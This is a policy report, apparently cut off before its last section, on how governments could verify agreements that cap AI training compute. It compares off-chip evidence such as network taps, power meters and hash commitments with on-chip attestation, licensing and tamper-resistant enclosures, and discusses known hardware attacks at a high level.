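# Off-chip verification of AI compute: what it can establish, what it cannot, and how it compares with on-chip mechanisms

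## What is being verified, by whom, and where the evidence comes from

AI compute verification means checking what a company or a state does with its AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run large AI models. Most of the literature dates from 2023 or later, and its concepts come from computer security and nuclear arms control. Off-chip verification uses evidence from outside the chips, gathered from network cables, power meters, repeated calculations, inspections and counts of hardware. On-chip verification uses functions that the manufacturer builds into the chip.

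Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the amount of computation either may spend on training any one AI model. Each government then has to verify that the other keeps to the cap. Both have large data centres full of AI chips, and the agreement leaves nearly all the work in them legal. From the street, a data centre training a forbidden model looks like one serving chatbot users. Going inside does not help much, because permitted and forbidden training need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, as Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Neither side will show its code or data to a rival.

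A US-China agreement to limit AI training is still hypothetical. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to a channel for AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In November they agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither commitment limits training, but researchers are already working on how to verify an agreement that would. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese, American and European researchers, argues that verification could widen the range of cross-border risks on which the two governments can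 cooperate.

### The parties and the machinery

The prover is the party under scrutiny, and the verifier checks its claims. In an agreement between two governments, each is both prover and verifier. A prover may also be a company that answers to a domestic regulator, and a verifier may be an international body. Cankaya's June 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes the worst case on both sides. A workable method then has to withstand a prover government that colludes with all its domestic companies, and an equally capable verifier government that wants to use inspections to steal model weights, code and training data.

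During training, chips process vast amounts of data and gradually adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a model. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer users' prompts. The same chips can do both, so counting chips cannot show whether their owner is keeping to a cap on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a proposed agreement under which owners of declared chips may run inference on existing models but may not carry out large-scale training.

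Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications. Shavit puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy nearly 13,000 chips for three months. Most proposals aim to detect jobs of roughly this size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its analysis to work that keeps thousands of high-end chips busy for several months. Detecting smaller jobs would require measuring computation more precisely and intruding into less powerful clusters and even consumer hardware.

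Each AI chip in a data centre has its own high-speed memory, which holds weights and the data in use. A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so engineers split the weights into pieces called shards, and the chips exchange results constantly during training. A server contains a few AI chips and an ordinary processor that manages them. Servers stand in racks, and cables join the racks into a cluster. Traffic between the data centre and the outside world is called "north-south", and traffic within the data centre is called "east-west". Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* uses these terms to sort the places where a verifier could attach a device. A meter on the supply lines can measure the electricity that reaches the racks.

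### Four questions

Baker and colleagues start from declarations, in which owners of large clusters report confidentially which clusters they own and what they ran on them. Suppose the prover declares 50,000 chips and reports that 8,000 of them trained a model in the spring while the rest served users. The verifier must then answer four questions.

1. Did the declared work run as declared? The verifier checks that the stated code and data really produced the stated model, and that the declared inference really produced the stated outputs.
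2. Does the declared work have the properties that the rules require? Under a training cap this means adding up the operations in the declared run. Under other rules it might mean testing the model for dangerous capabilities. A prover can declare everything truthfully and still be in breach, hoping that the verifier overlooks it.
3. Did the known data centres do anything else? Some of the 42,000 chips that supposedly served users may have spent their nights on an undeclared training run.
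4. Do other chips exist? A cluster missing from the declaration escapes every check on declared clusters.

If the verifier gets a good answer to all four questions, there is nowhere left for a large violation to take place. The scheme derives from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, which checks whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips rather than electricity or data because high-end AI chips have few other uses and fill large buildings. Electricity has many other uses, and a stolen dataset can be carried on a small device.

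A rational cheat will go where the checks are weakest, so a whole system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly its chance on the question it answers least well. Baker and colleagues note an exception, in which a prover combines a small violation in a declared data centre with a small hidden cluster, each below the threshold even though together they exceed it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a related danger, that a prover could do restricted research in a small secret cluster and then try to hide the compute-intensive final training run in a large, monitored data centre, because most of the computing power is there.

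The rule determines how many of the questions need an answer. A cap on the number of chips a country owns requires only a search for undeclared chips. A company's promise to serve customers with a particular model requires only a check that the declared work ran as declared. A cap on training demands more, because the verifier must establish that no training above the cap happened anywhere. However, it need not confirm every detail of the declared inference if it can establish that the chips declared for inference were not training.

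Other papers divide the problem differently. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose consent they need. A state can use satellites and financial intelligence without another state's consent, but it needs the other state's permission for inspections, and it needs rules for chip hardware before chips can report on their own use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the problem into three tasks: ensuring that monitored chips follow the rules, keeping new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. This division is useful for deciding which chips to bring under control. The four questions of Baker and colleagues are better for comparing evidence, because they separate what a chip did from whether the verifier knows the chip exists.

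### On-chip and off-chip

An on-chip mechanism is a verification or enforcement function inside the AI chip or its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. One example is attestation, in which the chip issues a cryptographically signed statement about its activity. An off-chip mechanism relies on devices or observations separate from the AI chip. Baker and colleagues count network taps (which copy or fingerprint the data in a cable), sensors for power draw and similar quantities, and separate computers that analyse the results as off-chip. They also include physical checks of chip locations, because these depend on neither on-chip features nor what employees disclose. Whistleblowers, interviews and espionage form a third group.

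The proposals rarely rely on just one family. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated, four include on-chip verification. Those four also include off-chip verification, and seven of the eight include on-site inspectors.

Some mechanisms are hard to classify as on-chip or off-chip. The best-known case is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), a design that seals a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip to monitor the instructions and data passing to and from the chip. Baker and colleagues class it as an off-chip network tap, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it under on-chip metering. The disagreement is only over whether a device in the same enclosure counts as part of the chip.

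Location checks are also partly off-chip and partly on-chip, but in a different way. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a version in which servers around the world send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply that returns within ten milliseconds comes from at most 1,000 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes the same technique for enforcing export controls. The timing is measured outside the chip, but the verifier also has to know that this particular chip replied, so the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracts the key can have another machine reply in the chip's place.

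If the prover gained full control of the AI chip's internals, a power meter or network tap would still record correctly, and so would the FlexHEG processor as long as its enclosure held. The location check would fail, so for security purposes it belongs with the on-chip mechanisms, even though half of its equipment is in other buildings.

### Hash commitments

In most off-chip designs, the verifier wants records that nobody can rewrite later, and the prover wants to keep those records secret. Hash commitments meet both demands. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" with a capital letter gives one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has the word can recompute the string. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the input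 from the string or find a second input that gives the same string.

Suppose that in March the prover hashes its activity log and sends the verifier the resulting 64-character string. The verifier has only this string until September, when it picks March for a check. The prover then brings the log to a computer that both sides have secured, and the computer hashes it again. If the prover has changed even one digit of the log since March, the two strings will differ. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes hashing as a way to identify data securely without revealing any of it. If the log could only read "training" or "inference", however, the verifier could hash both words and see which one matched, so the prover adds a long random number to short records before hashing them.

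A matching hash shows that the log has not changed since March, but the log could already have been false then. It therefore matters what is hashed and which device computes the hash. A prover that hashes its own log commits only to its own account of events, whereas a device on the cable that hashes the passing traffic commits the prover to what its machines actually sent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes such devices for every data-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world, so that an auditor can later demand the traffic behind any chosen hash.

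### How much detection is enough

Spot checks leave most of the record unexamined, so some cheating may succeed. Whether that matters depends on what kind of cheat the verifier expects. Cryptographers had long designed protocols either for participants who follow the rules but snoop or for malicious ones who will do anything, and full protection against the malicious kind is computationally demanding. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) introduced an intermediate type, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Against this adversary, a protocol needs only a high enough "deterrence factor", the minimum probability that it detects an attempt to cheat.

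Cankaya carries the idea over to AI agreements. Cheating does not pay when

probability of detection × cost of exposure > expected gain.

In a hypothetical case, a prover gains 100 units from a secret model and loses 400 if it is exposed, counting sanctions, lost trust and a rival that abandons its own restraint. To deter the prover, the verifier needs a detection probability above 100/400, or 25 percent. If each month of monitoring has a 3 percent chance of exposing a forbidden run, a three-month run faces a total risk of 1 − 0.97³, about 9 percent. The expected loss is 35 units, so the prover goes ahead. A twelve-month run faces a risk of 1 − 0.97¹², about 31 percent, and an expected loss of 122 units, so the prover is deterred even though the risk in any single month is small.

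This calculation favors the verifier in several ways. It treats the months as independent, but Cankaya points out that a state can secretly rehearse an attack on a replica of the monitoring equipment, and a method that works reliably there will probably work every month. In that case, the risk of detection over a year is little higher than over a month. Deterrence also requires the loss from exposure to exceed the gain. If a government values a secret model at 500 units, a loss of 400 will not deter it even if detection is certain. I think this is the most serious limit on the approach, because the agreements that most need verification are those where the parties believe the gain would be enormous.

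The verifier must also establish whether the prover is to blame for an alarm. A hash that fails to match may point to cheating, a faulty memory chip or a bug in the checking software, and the mismatch alone does not show which. If the prover can pass off half of all alarms as malfunctions, the 25 percent threshold in the example rises to 50 percent. But false alarms will wreck the agreement if the verifier treats every malfunction as a breach. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or intent. The prover could not avoid blame by refusing to cooperate because, as Shavit observes, a refusal would itself suggest guilt, much as it does in a financial audit.

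### Where the idea started

Much of this work starts from Shavit's 2023 proposal, which placed the crucial evidence on the chip. At random moments, the chip's firmware would pause the computation, copy the shard of weights in memory to the prover's own storage and keep a hash of the copy for the verifier. The timing had to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and read out the hashes. For each hash, the prover would have to supply a training transcript (the data, settings and intermediate weights that led to that snapshot). The verifier would then test whether the transcript was genuine, using a check related to an existing technique, proof-of-learning. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that inspectors could sample from all of them.

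The sampling mathematics explains why the proposal concentrated on large runs. Let q be the share of the prover's chips that take part in a forbidden run, and r the chance that a participating chip has logged a snapshot in the period under review. To catch at least one such chip with probability p, inspectors need about

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q·r)

samples over the length of the run. Take a prover with 100,000 H100 chips and a year-long run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, which needs about 4,000 of them, so that q is 0.04. With one snapshot every ten days on average and a review period of thirty days, r is 0.95. For a 90 percent chance of detection, Shavit arrives at about 60 chips a year. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would need only ten chips for a year, and catching it would take some 24,300 inspections.

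Shavit acknowledged the plan's weaknesses. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its protections, so the plan included physical inspections for tampering. Firmware had no simple way to distinguish neural network training from other workloads, such as climate simulations, so some chips would have to stay exempt.

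Since 2024 researchers have proposed moving part of the task to external devices. Scher and Thiergart judged that one form of FlexHEG could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It outlined a scheme with special-purpose devices in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides verify. Cankaya goes furthest and asks for equipment that works with the chips already in service, takes weeks or months to deploy, and contains no digital processor that both governments have to trust.

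## The case for evidence produced by the chip itself

A power meter records watts and a network tap records packets, so a verifier has to infer from them which program the chips were running. The chip itself holds the program, the weights and the data, and a direct record of these does not depend on that inference. For this reason, Baker and colleagues expect that security features built into chips could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than any other method.

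*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that much of the technology is already on the market. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. A few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only they would have to agree for every new AI chip to carry such mechanisms. Governments could later change the rules with a software update.

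Evidence from the chip can also protect a developer's secrets. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that issue signed measurements of the work they have done. A regulator could learn that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations without learning anything else about the model. Unlike a power meter, a chip can also block forbidden work.

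### From secure boot to workload certificates

A chip's report on itself is only as reliable as the software that produces it, so the procedure has to start when the chip powers up. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone with a public key can check but only the holder of the matching private key can create. Nvidia fuses a private key into each H100 chip at the factory.

**Secure boot** checks firmware before the chip runs it and blocks any that lacks an approved signature. Some chips also reject old versions, so that an owner cannot go back to one with a known flaw. The manufacturer normally decides which firmware to approve. If the verifier does not trust the manufacturer, Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the manufacturer's key and letting the verifier approve firmware instead.

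**Attestation** lets a remote verifier check what the chip has loaded. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip hashes its firmware and software, signs the hash together with the nonce, and sends back the result. The verifier then compares the hash with that of the approved software. Without the nonce, the prover could save a valid answer and send it again after changing the software.

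**Confidential computing** runs a program in an isolated and encrypted area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It helps when both sides have secrets. For example, a verifier may want to test whether a model can help build biological weapons but refuse to show its questions to the prover, who in turn refuses to hand over the model's weights. Both sides inspect the testing program beforehand and encrypt their material so that only this program, on this hardware, can use it. The hardware runs the test and signs a result, which may be no more than "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and the privacy-software organisation OpenMined.

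**Workload certificates** build on these functions. In the version that Baker and colleagues outline, the prover loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference, and which parts of memory will hold the weights, training data and users' data. The chip's system software then checks these labels against the code and data in use, because a prover could disguise newly trained weights as harmless output. One clue that a job is training is that the chips repeatedly pool their updates to the weights. If the labels pass these checks, the chip signs a certificate that this code and data produced this result. The software can test the model against the rules immediately, or log the evidence for a later test on a trusted cluster.

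Simpler versions are under development. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab use keys in the server's central processor (CPU) and in the AI chip to sign a record of the software present at the start. Another key signs any code or data that the developer loads afterwards. An auditor with the full logs can check how the developer trained the model. The developer can still run another job outside the protected environment, where nothing signs a record.

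The difficulty of producing a certificate depends heavily on what it has to prove. O'Gara and colleagues treat signing a count of operations and recognizing AI training among other jobs as separate tasks. Proving that a training set contained no weapons data is harder still, because the checking software must determine what the data are. Matching low-level chip activity to the prover's labels automatically and reliably is still an open problem.

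### How a count exposes a missing certificate

A prover might run a forbidden job, receive a truthful certificate for it and delete the certificate. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that each chip keep a count of its certificates in secure storage that only the approved system software can change. The count includes certificates still in preparation, so a prover cannot hide a job by leaving it unfinished.

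If a chip's counter reads 212 when the verifier checks it in January and 240 in February, the prover must hand over 28 certificates. If it hands over only 27, the verifier knows that a job is missing, even if the prover has destroyed every other trace of it. The chip signs each reading together with a new nonce, so the prover cannot submit January's count again.

The count does not show how large each job was, since a two-minute test and a two-month training run each add one. If each certificate also records how many chip-hours the job took, the verifier can calculate how much computation is unaccounted for. A thousand chips working for thirty days provide 720,000 chip-hours, so if the certificates add up to 650,000, the prover has 70,000 to explain. This calculation works only if the verifier knows how many chips there are and can check any claim that some of them stood idle.

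Both methods assume that the approved firmware was running the whole time. A prover might disable it between checks or connect the certified chips to others that issue no certificates. Baker and colleagues propose a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. They also propose that each chip check its neighbours for valid certificates before joining a cluster with them. These measures close those two gaps, but they require the chip to perform more functions securely while a hostile owner has physical access to it.

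### Licences, locks and off-switches

Enforcement mechanisms could make an undeclared cluster useless, even though certificates cannot expose it. The main proposal is offline licensing. A licence is a signed message that permits one chip to do a fixed amount of work, and a meter on the chip tracks how much remains. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops. One design by RAND, an American research institute, cuts performance to 1 percent of normal. Intel already sells a related product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks functions of its processors after the customer pays for a licence.

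O'Gara and colleagues explain how to prevent simple forgeries. The chip checks the issuer's signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot modify. Each licence carries the chip's identity number, so it will not work on another chip. It also carries a serial number, which must be higher than the last one used. The meter could count operations, memory transfers or energy, but clock cycles are easier to track and harder to falsify. But anyone who can tamper with the meter or the slowdown function can use the chip beyond what its licence allows, without forging a new one.

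Baker and colleagues describe what they call compliance-locked chips, whose licences the verifier renews only after seeing certificates for permitted work. A secret cluster would soon run out of licences, even if the verifier never found the building. But the lock covers only chips that contain it, so the verifier still has to find older chips and make sure that every factory builds the lock into new ones.

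Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to remove the single point of failure. His design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, and each controls some simple but essential function, such as an addition or the routing of data. A block works as follows:

1. At power-on, its usage allowance is zero.
2. It generates a nonce and sends it out to the licensing authority.
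3. The authority signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature.
4. A valid licence raises the allowance, and every operation lowers it by one.
5. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded room without an internet connection. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The administrative load is heavier. If a million chips had a thousand blocks each and every block needed two licences a day, the authority would have to issue two billion licences daily.

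Petrie designed the system mainly to resist a secret billion-dollar project by a non-state group that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats a government that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case. Such a government may have helped design or manufacture the chips and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

Whoever controls the licences can shut down another country's data centres. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari considers this political problem the main objection to remote disablement. Several governments could share the signing keys so that none could withhold a licence alone, but Ansari found no detailed design for this. Sharing also risks deadlock, and if someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would stop permanently. Baker and colleagues describe a milder option in which a few of the prover's own chips approve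 the licences while the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier then learns of every licence but cannot block any.

### FlexHEG on the border between chip and outside device

Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple proposed FlexHEG in 2024 to get detailed evidence from an AI chip without trusting the chip's own security. Their design seals a second processor, the "guarantee processor", in an enclosure with the AI chip. This processor can be small and slow enough for outsiders to audit, and its designers can publish its plans without revealing how the AI chip works.

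In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data and instructions reach the AI chip through a component that the guarantee processor can read. The processor also tracks the data moving between chips, because a single chip's work may look like ordinary matrix multiplication whatever its purpose. It encrypts traffic leaving the enclosure and controls which other chips receive the keys, so it has a record of which chips belong to the cluster. It checks this evidence against the agreed rule and then signs a certificate, and the underlying data never leave the enclosure.

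A monitoring device placed closer to the chip can observe more of its activity but must process data faster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything that passes between an H100 and its memory would take work equal to 11 percent of the chip's computing power, compared with about 3 percent for the fast links between chips and about 0.5 percent for the slower connection to the wider network. The network connection is also the easiest place to retrofit a device, because an operator can replace the server's network card. Amazon already fits its own network cards in systems built around Nvidia chips. But a network card sits on the path between servers, so to monitor activity inside a server it must read the AI chip's memory through other components, which a sophisticated owner might manipulate.

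An enclosure used for verification only has to show that someone opened it, but one used for enforcement must disable the chip before an intruder can remove the controls, perhaps with a destructive voltage surge. Either must also let heat escape, up to 1,200 watts from an Nvidia B200 chip. A larger enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to build, but parts inside will eventually fail, and technicians cannot repair them without breaking the seal.

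FlexHEG can treat the AI chip as a black box, as an off-chip tap does, but like an on-chip mechanism it depends on a secret key inside equipment that the prover owns and houses. If the enclosure fails, the prover may be able to falsify both the readings and the certificate. The strongest versions of FlexHEG also need changes to the hardware around the chip.

When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they cannot say what each attack would cost. If opening an enclosure cost $100,000 and each held one chip, gaining access to 4,000 chips would cost $400 million, which a government might be willing to pay for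 a secret frontier model.

### The record of broken hardware

Attackers have repeatedly defeated the kinds of security features that on-chip verification needs. Baker and colleagues recall that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Some vulnerabilities, though not all, let an attacker forge an attestation.

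In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device to read the traffic between a server's CPU and its memory. The device's parts cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers extracted secret attestation keys from Intel and AMD machines, including fully updated machines with trusted status, and used the keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing as well. Nvidia's scheme relies on the CPU to check the AI chip's reports, so an attacker can undermine those reports without breaking the AI chip.

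Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report that passes every check. The verifier can revoke the key if it learns of the theft, but nothing in the false report reveals the theft.

AMD confirmed the attack in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigation, because the product was not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position. That position is reasonable for a company that rents computers in a guarded building and worries about other customers or a hacked operating system. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack physically, and that a full repair requires changes to the memory encryption hardware inside the CPU. Under an international agreement, however, the guards work for the prover, so they cannot be relied on to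 prevent physical attacks.

Keeping people away from the machines would not always be enough. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which first-generation AMD SEV-SNP processors derive their attestation keys.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but named no algorithms. Attestation relies on digital signatures, so the weaknesses could affect it, but it is unclear from the announcement whether they affect any scheme used in AI chips. Ansari had already noted that the cryptography in some security hardware cannot be changed after manufacture, so replacing a broken algorithm would mean replacing the hardware.

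### Untrusted makers and the cost of replacement

Cloud customers usually trust the company that designed the chip, but rival governments may not. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced confidential computing for AI chips. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each government might have to accept signatures from chips designed by the other's companies. A designer could leave a hidden way around the controls or keep copies of the keys. It could also understate a chip's speed, giving the prover computing power that would not show up in any compute accounting. Even if the design is honest, the factory could alter it.

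Owners can fix some flaws with new firmware, but not a faulty circuit or a flaw in the first program that runs at power-on, if that program is stored in read-only memory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped roughly that many data-centre chips in 2023, and its sales have grown quickly since, so replacing the whole stock would now cost more. This cost gives both governments a reason to play down a flaw once their agreement relies on the chips.

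Chipmakers have had little commercial reason to prevent this. Security checks can slow a chip or delay its release, and the people Baker and colleagues interviewed said that hardware companies rarely ask leading academic laboratories to attack their products. On-chip verification makes this conflict between security and commercial goals worse because the same chip has to run the workload and provide the evidence. Improving its security may therefore require a new AI chip.

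False alarms give operators their own reason for reluctance. O'Gara and colleagues warn that these alarms could interrupt training even if each chip rarely produces one. If each enclosure gave a false alarm once in ten years on average, a data centre with 10,000 enclosures would get almost three a day.

### What better hardware could fix

Supporters reply that the record reflects how companies have built these chips so far, and that companies could build them differently. Breaking the iPhone's secure boot was common in the early 2010s. By 2024, publicly known methods worked only on phones running an operating system several years out of date. Apple had good commercial reasons to keep improving, and chipmakers would have similar reasons if access to foreign markets depended on security. CNAS proposed that the US government offer such access in return for specific security features.

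A dedicated security module, a separate region of the chip that handles only keys and security checks, would help because it contains less code and fewer circuits in which to make mistakes. Most of the security experts whom Baker and colleagues asked about such modules favoured them. Nvidia's chips instead used a processor with broader duties. Petrie and Aarne view that processor more favourably because Nvidia appears to have proved mathematically that some of its security logic is correct. However, such a proof covers only the logic, and an attacker with a probe may be able to bypass that logic.

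Open designs address the fear of hidden functions, because both governments could examine the plans of a security module. Open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already exist. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the answer that at least two of them give, so that a backdoor in one could not change the result on its own.

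Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors could check by taking random chips apart layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the plans. If 5 percent of the chips contained an altered circuit, a sample of 59 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A modern chip can have up to a hundred layers, but Baker and colleagues propose saving time by removing a different number of layers from each of many copies and scanning them in parallel, or by examining only the security module. The inspection destroys the chips, and it does not show that the published design is free of flaws, which is harder to establish. The inspectors must also examine the memory that holds the firmware.

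Such checks work best for a small, open module, but a complete AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors and its maker's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may do less harm than companies fear, since thieves have reportedly taken much of this information already. This argument may persuade a government more easily than it persuades a chipmaker with domestic competitors.

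Ansari argues that hardware need only reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than resist it perfectly. Seals and random inspections can deter a prover that wants to avoid exposure, even if it knows how to open the chip. This standard works against covert cheating but does not restrain a government that openly leaves the agreement and keeps its chips. In that case, CNAS's operating licences would need hardware that resists the attack itself. TEE.fail also shows that the seal must cover the whole server, including the CPU and its memory, because a prover that can remove the attack device before an inspection may leave a clean AI chip and keep the stolen key.

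### How close the mechanisms are to use

Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms in April 2026 on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings come from published work, and where sources disagreed Ansari chose the more cautious view. The mechanisms rated deployable include inspections, export controls and the use of cloud providers' billing records. The main on-chip proposals and FlexHEG all fall lower:

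| Mechanism | Rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation and licensing built on commercial features | Near-term | Weak against a state with physical access |
| The same mechanism, secure against states | Requires R&D | Physical security |
| Confidential computing as evidence about AI workloads | Requires R&D | Size of training runs; leaks through power use or timing |
| On-chip counting of operations | Requires R&D | No working prototype suited to governance |
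| FlexHEG certificates | Requires R&D | Years of work on the enclosure |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D | New chips must replace old ones |
| Remote slowdown or shutdown | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Control over the licences |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Speculative | No prototype or agreed system for sharing keys |

The H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and data transfers that could be used for metering, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for verification because Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and firmware can access them. They could still help a domestic regulator working with cooperative cloud companies. A FlexHEG prototype exists, but it measures the chip's power use from outside and lacks the interlock's access to data.

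CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could develop adequately secure on-chip mechanisms in 18 months to four years of serious work. New chips would then have to replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add the features to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start. If they started in December 2026, the transition would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034, or later if sales of new chips slowed. Petrie and Aarne had wanted deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the rest of the decade. Their faster options are retrofitted devices and new firmware, which rely more heavily on the security of chips already in use.

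More recently, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI published *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), its account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that May. It reported that confidential computing could already prove that a machine had loaded a particular model and that nobody had changed the code. But the available versions required trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer, and were generally unsuitable for training or running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. FAR.AI concluded that attestations from inside a data centre that a hostile state controls would probably not be enough on their own.

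The participants saw better near-term prospects for proving which version of a model answers a user's request. An AI company has its own reasons to want such proof, since it would expose an employee or intruder who had secretly changed the model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype.

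## The case for evidence gathered outside the chip

An AI chip that verifies its own work has to be both fast and secure. Baker and colleagues suggest running workloads on AI chips and checking them with separate hardware built for security. The AI chip's flaws then don't need to be fixed for verification to work, because the verifier doesn't rely on the chip's reports about itself.

### Equipment for chips already in use

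Any agreement would begin with millions of AI chips already in data centres, and operators can fit external devices to many of them. Mistakes are also cheaper to correct, because the owner can replace a flawed network tap and keep the AI chip. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification equipment if it costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost $120 billion, so verification equipment for them would have to cost less than $1.2 billion to meet the 1 percent target. Both percentages are targets, since nobody has yet built the whole system.

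Similar equipment is already on the market. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and record the traffic on its trading network. However, an exchange chooses its own supplier and guards its own building, which neither side can fully do under an agreement between rivals.

A competitive AI chip needs the most advanced fabrication, but a sensor or a networking device usually does not. *Verification for International AI Governance* says two governments could therefore make such devices together in an older factory, or buy them and test them. Designers can also publish the full design of a simple device. One expert told Baker and colleagues about a laboratory that does 90 percent of its attack testing on open-source hardware, because it is easier to study and its developers are more willing to make changes. Separate hardware makes the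 security problem easier but does not solve it. Dedicated security devices also have a poor record, as the graduate student's attack on Intel's certified module showed.

*Verification for International AI Governance* identifies time as the biggest difference between on-chip and off-chip hardware. A new on-chip function might require the cooperation of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and would then take years to spread through the world's stock of chips. Off-chip devices might take as little as several months of focused effort. That figure is optimistic, and the study also identifies many open questions about the difficulty, cost and time of installing network devices at scale.

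The study proposes using the network devices alongside confidential computing, an on-chip mechanism that some leading chips already offer. Both would produce hash commitments for later examination, but their security would depend on different hardware, so an attacker would have to defeat both.

Baker and colleagues are more cautious about outside evidence. Keeping the margin of error small might require a tap or sensor on every AI chip, and Nvidia alone was expected to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise. They think off-chip verification works best when a small undeclared share of computing would do little harm. The same share becomes more dangerous as the number of chips grows and developers need less computing power to reach a given level of AI capability. Off-chip evidence may therefore suit the early years of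 an agreement better than the later ones, unless societies become better at withstanding harmful uses of AI.

### The argument about silicon

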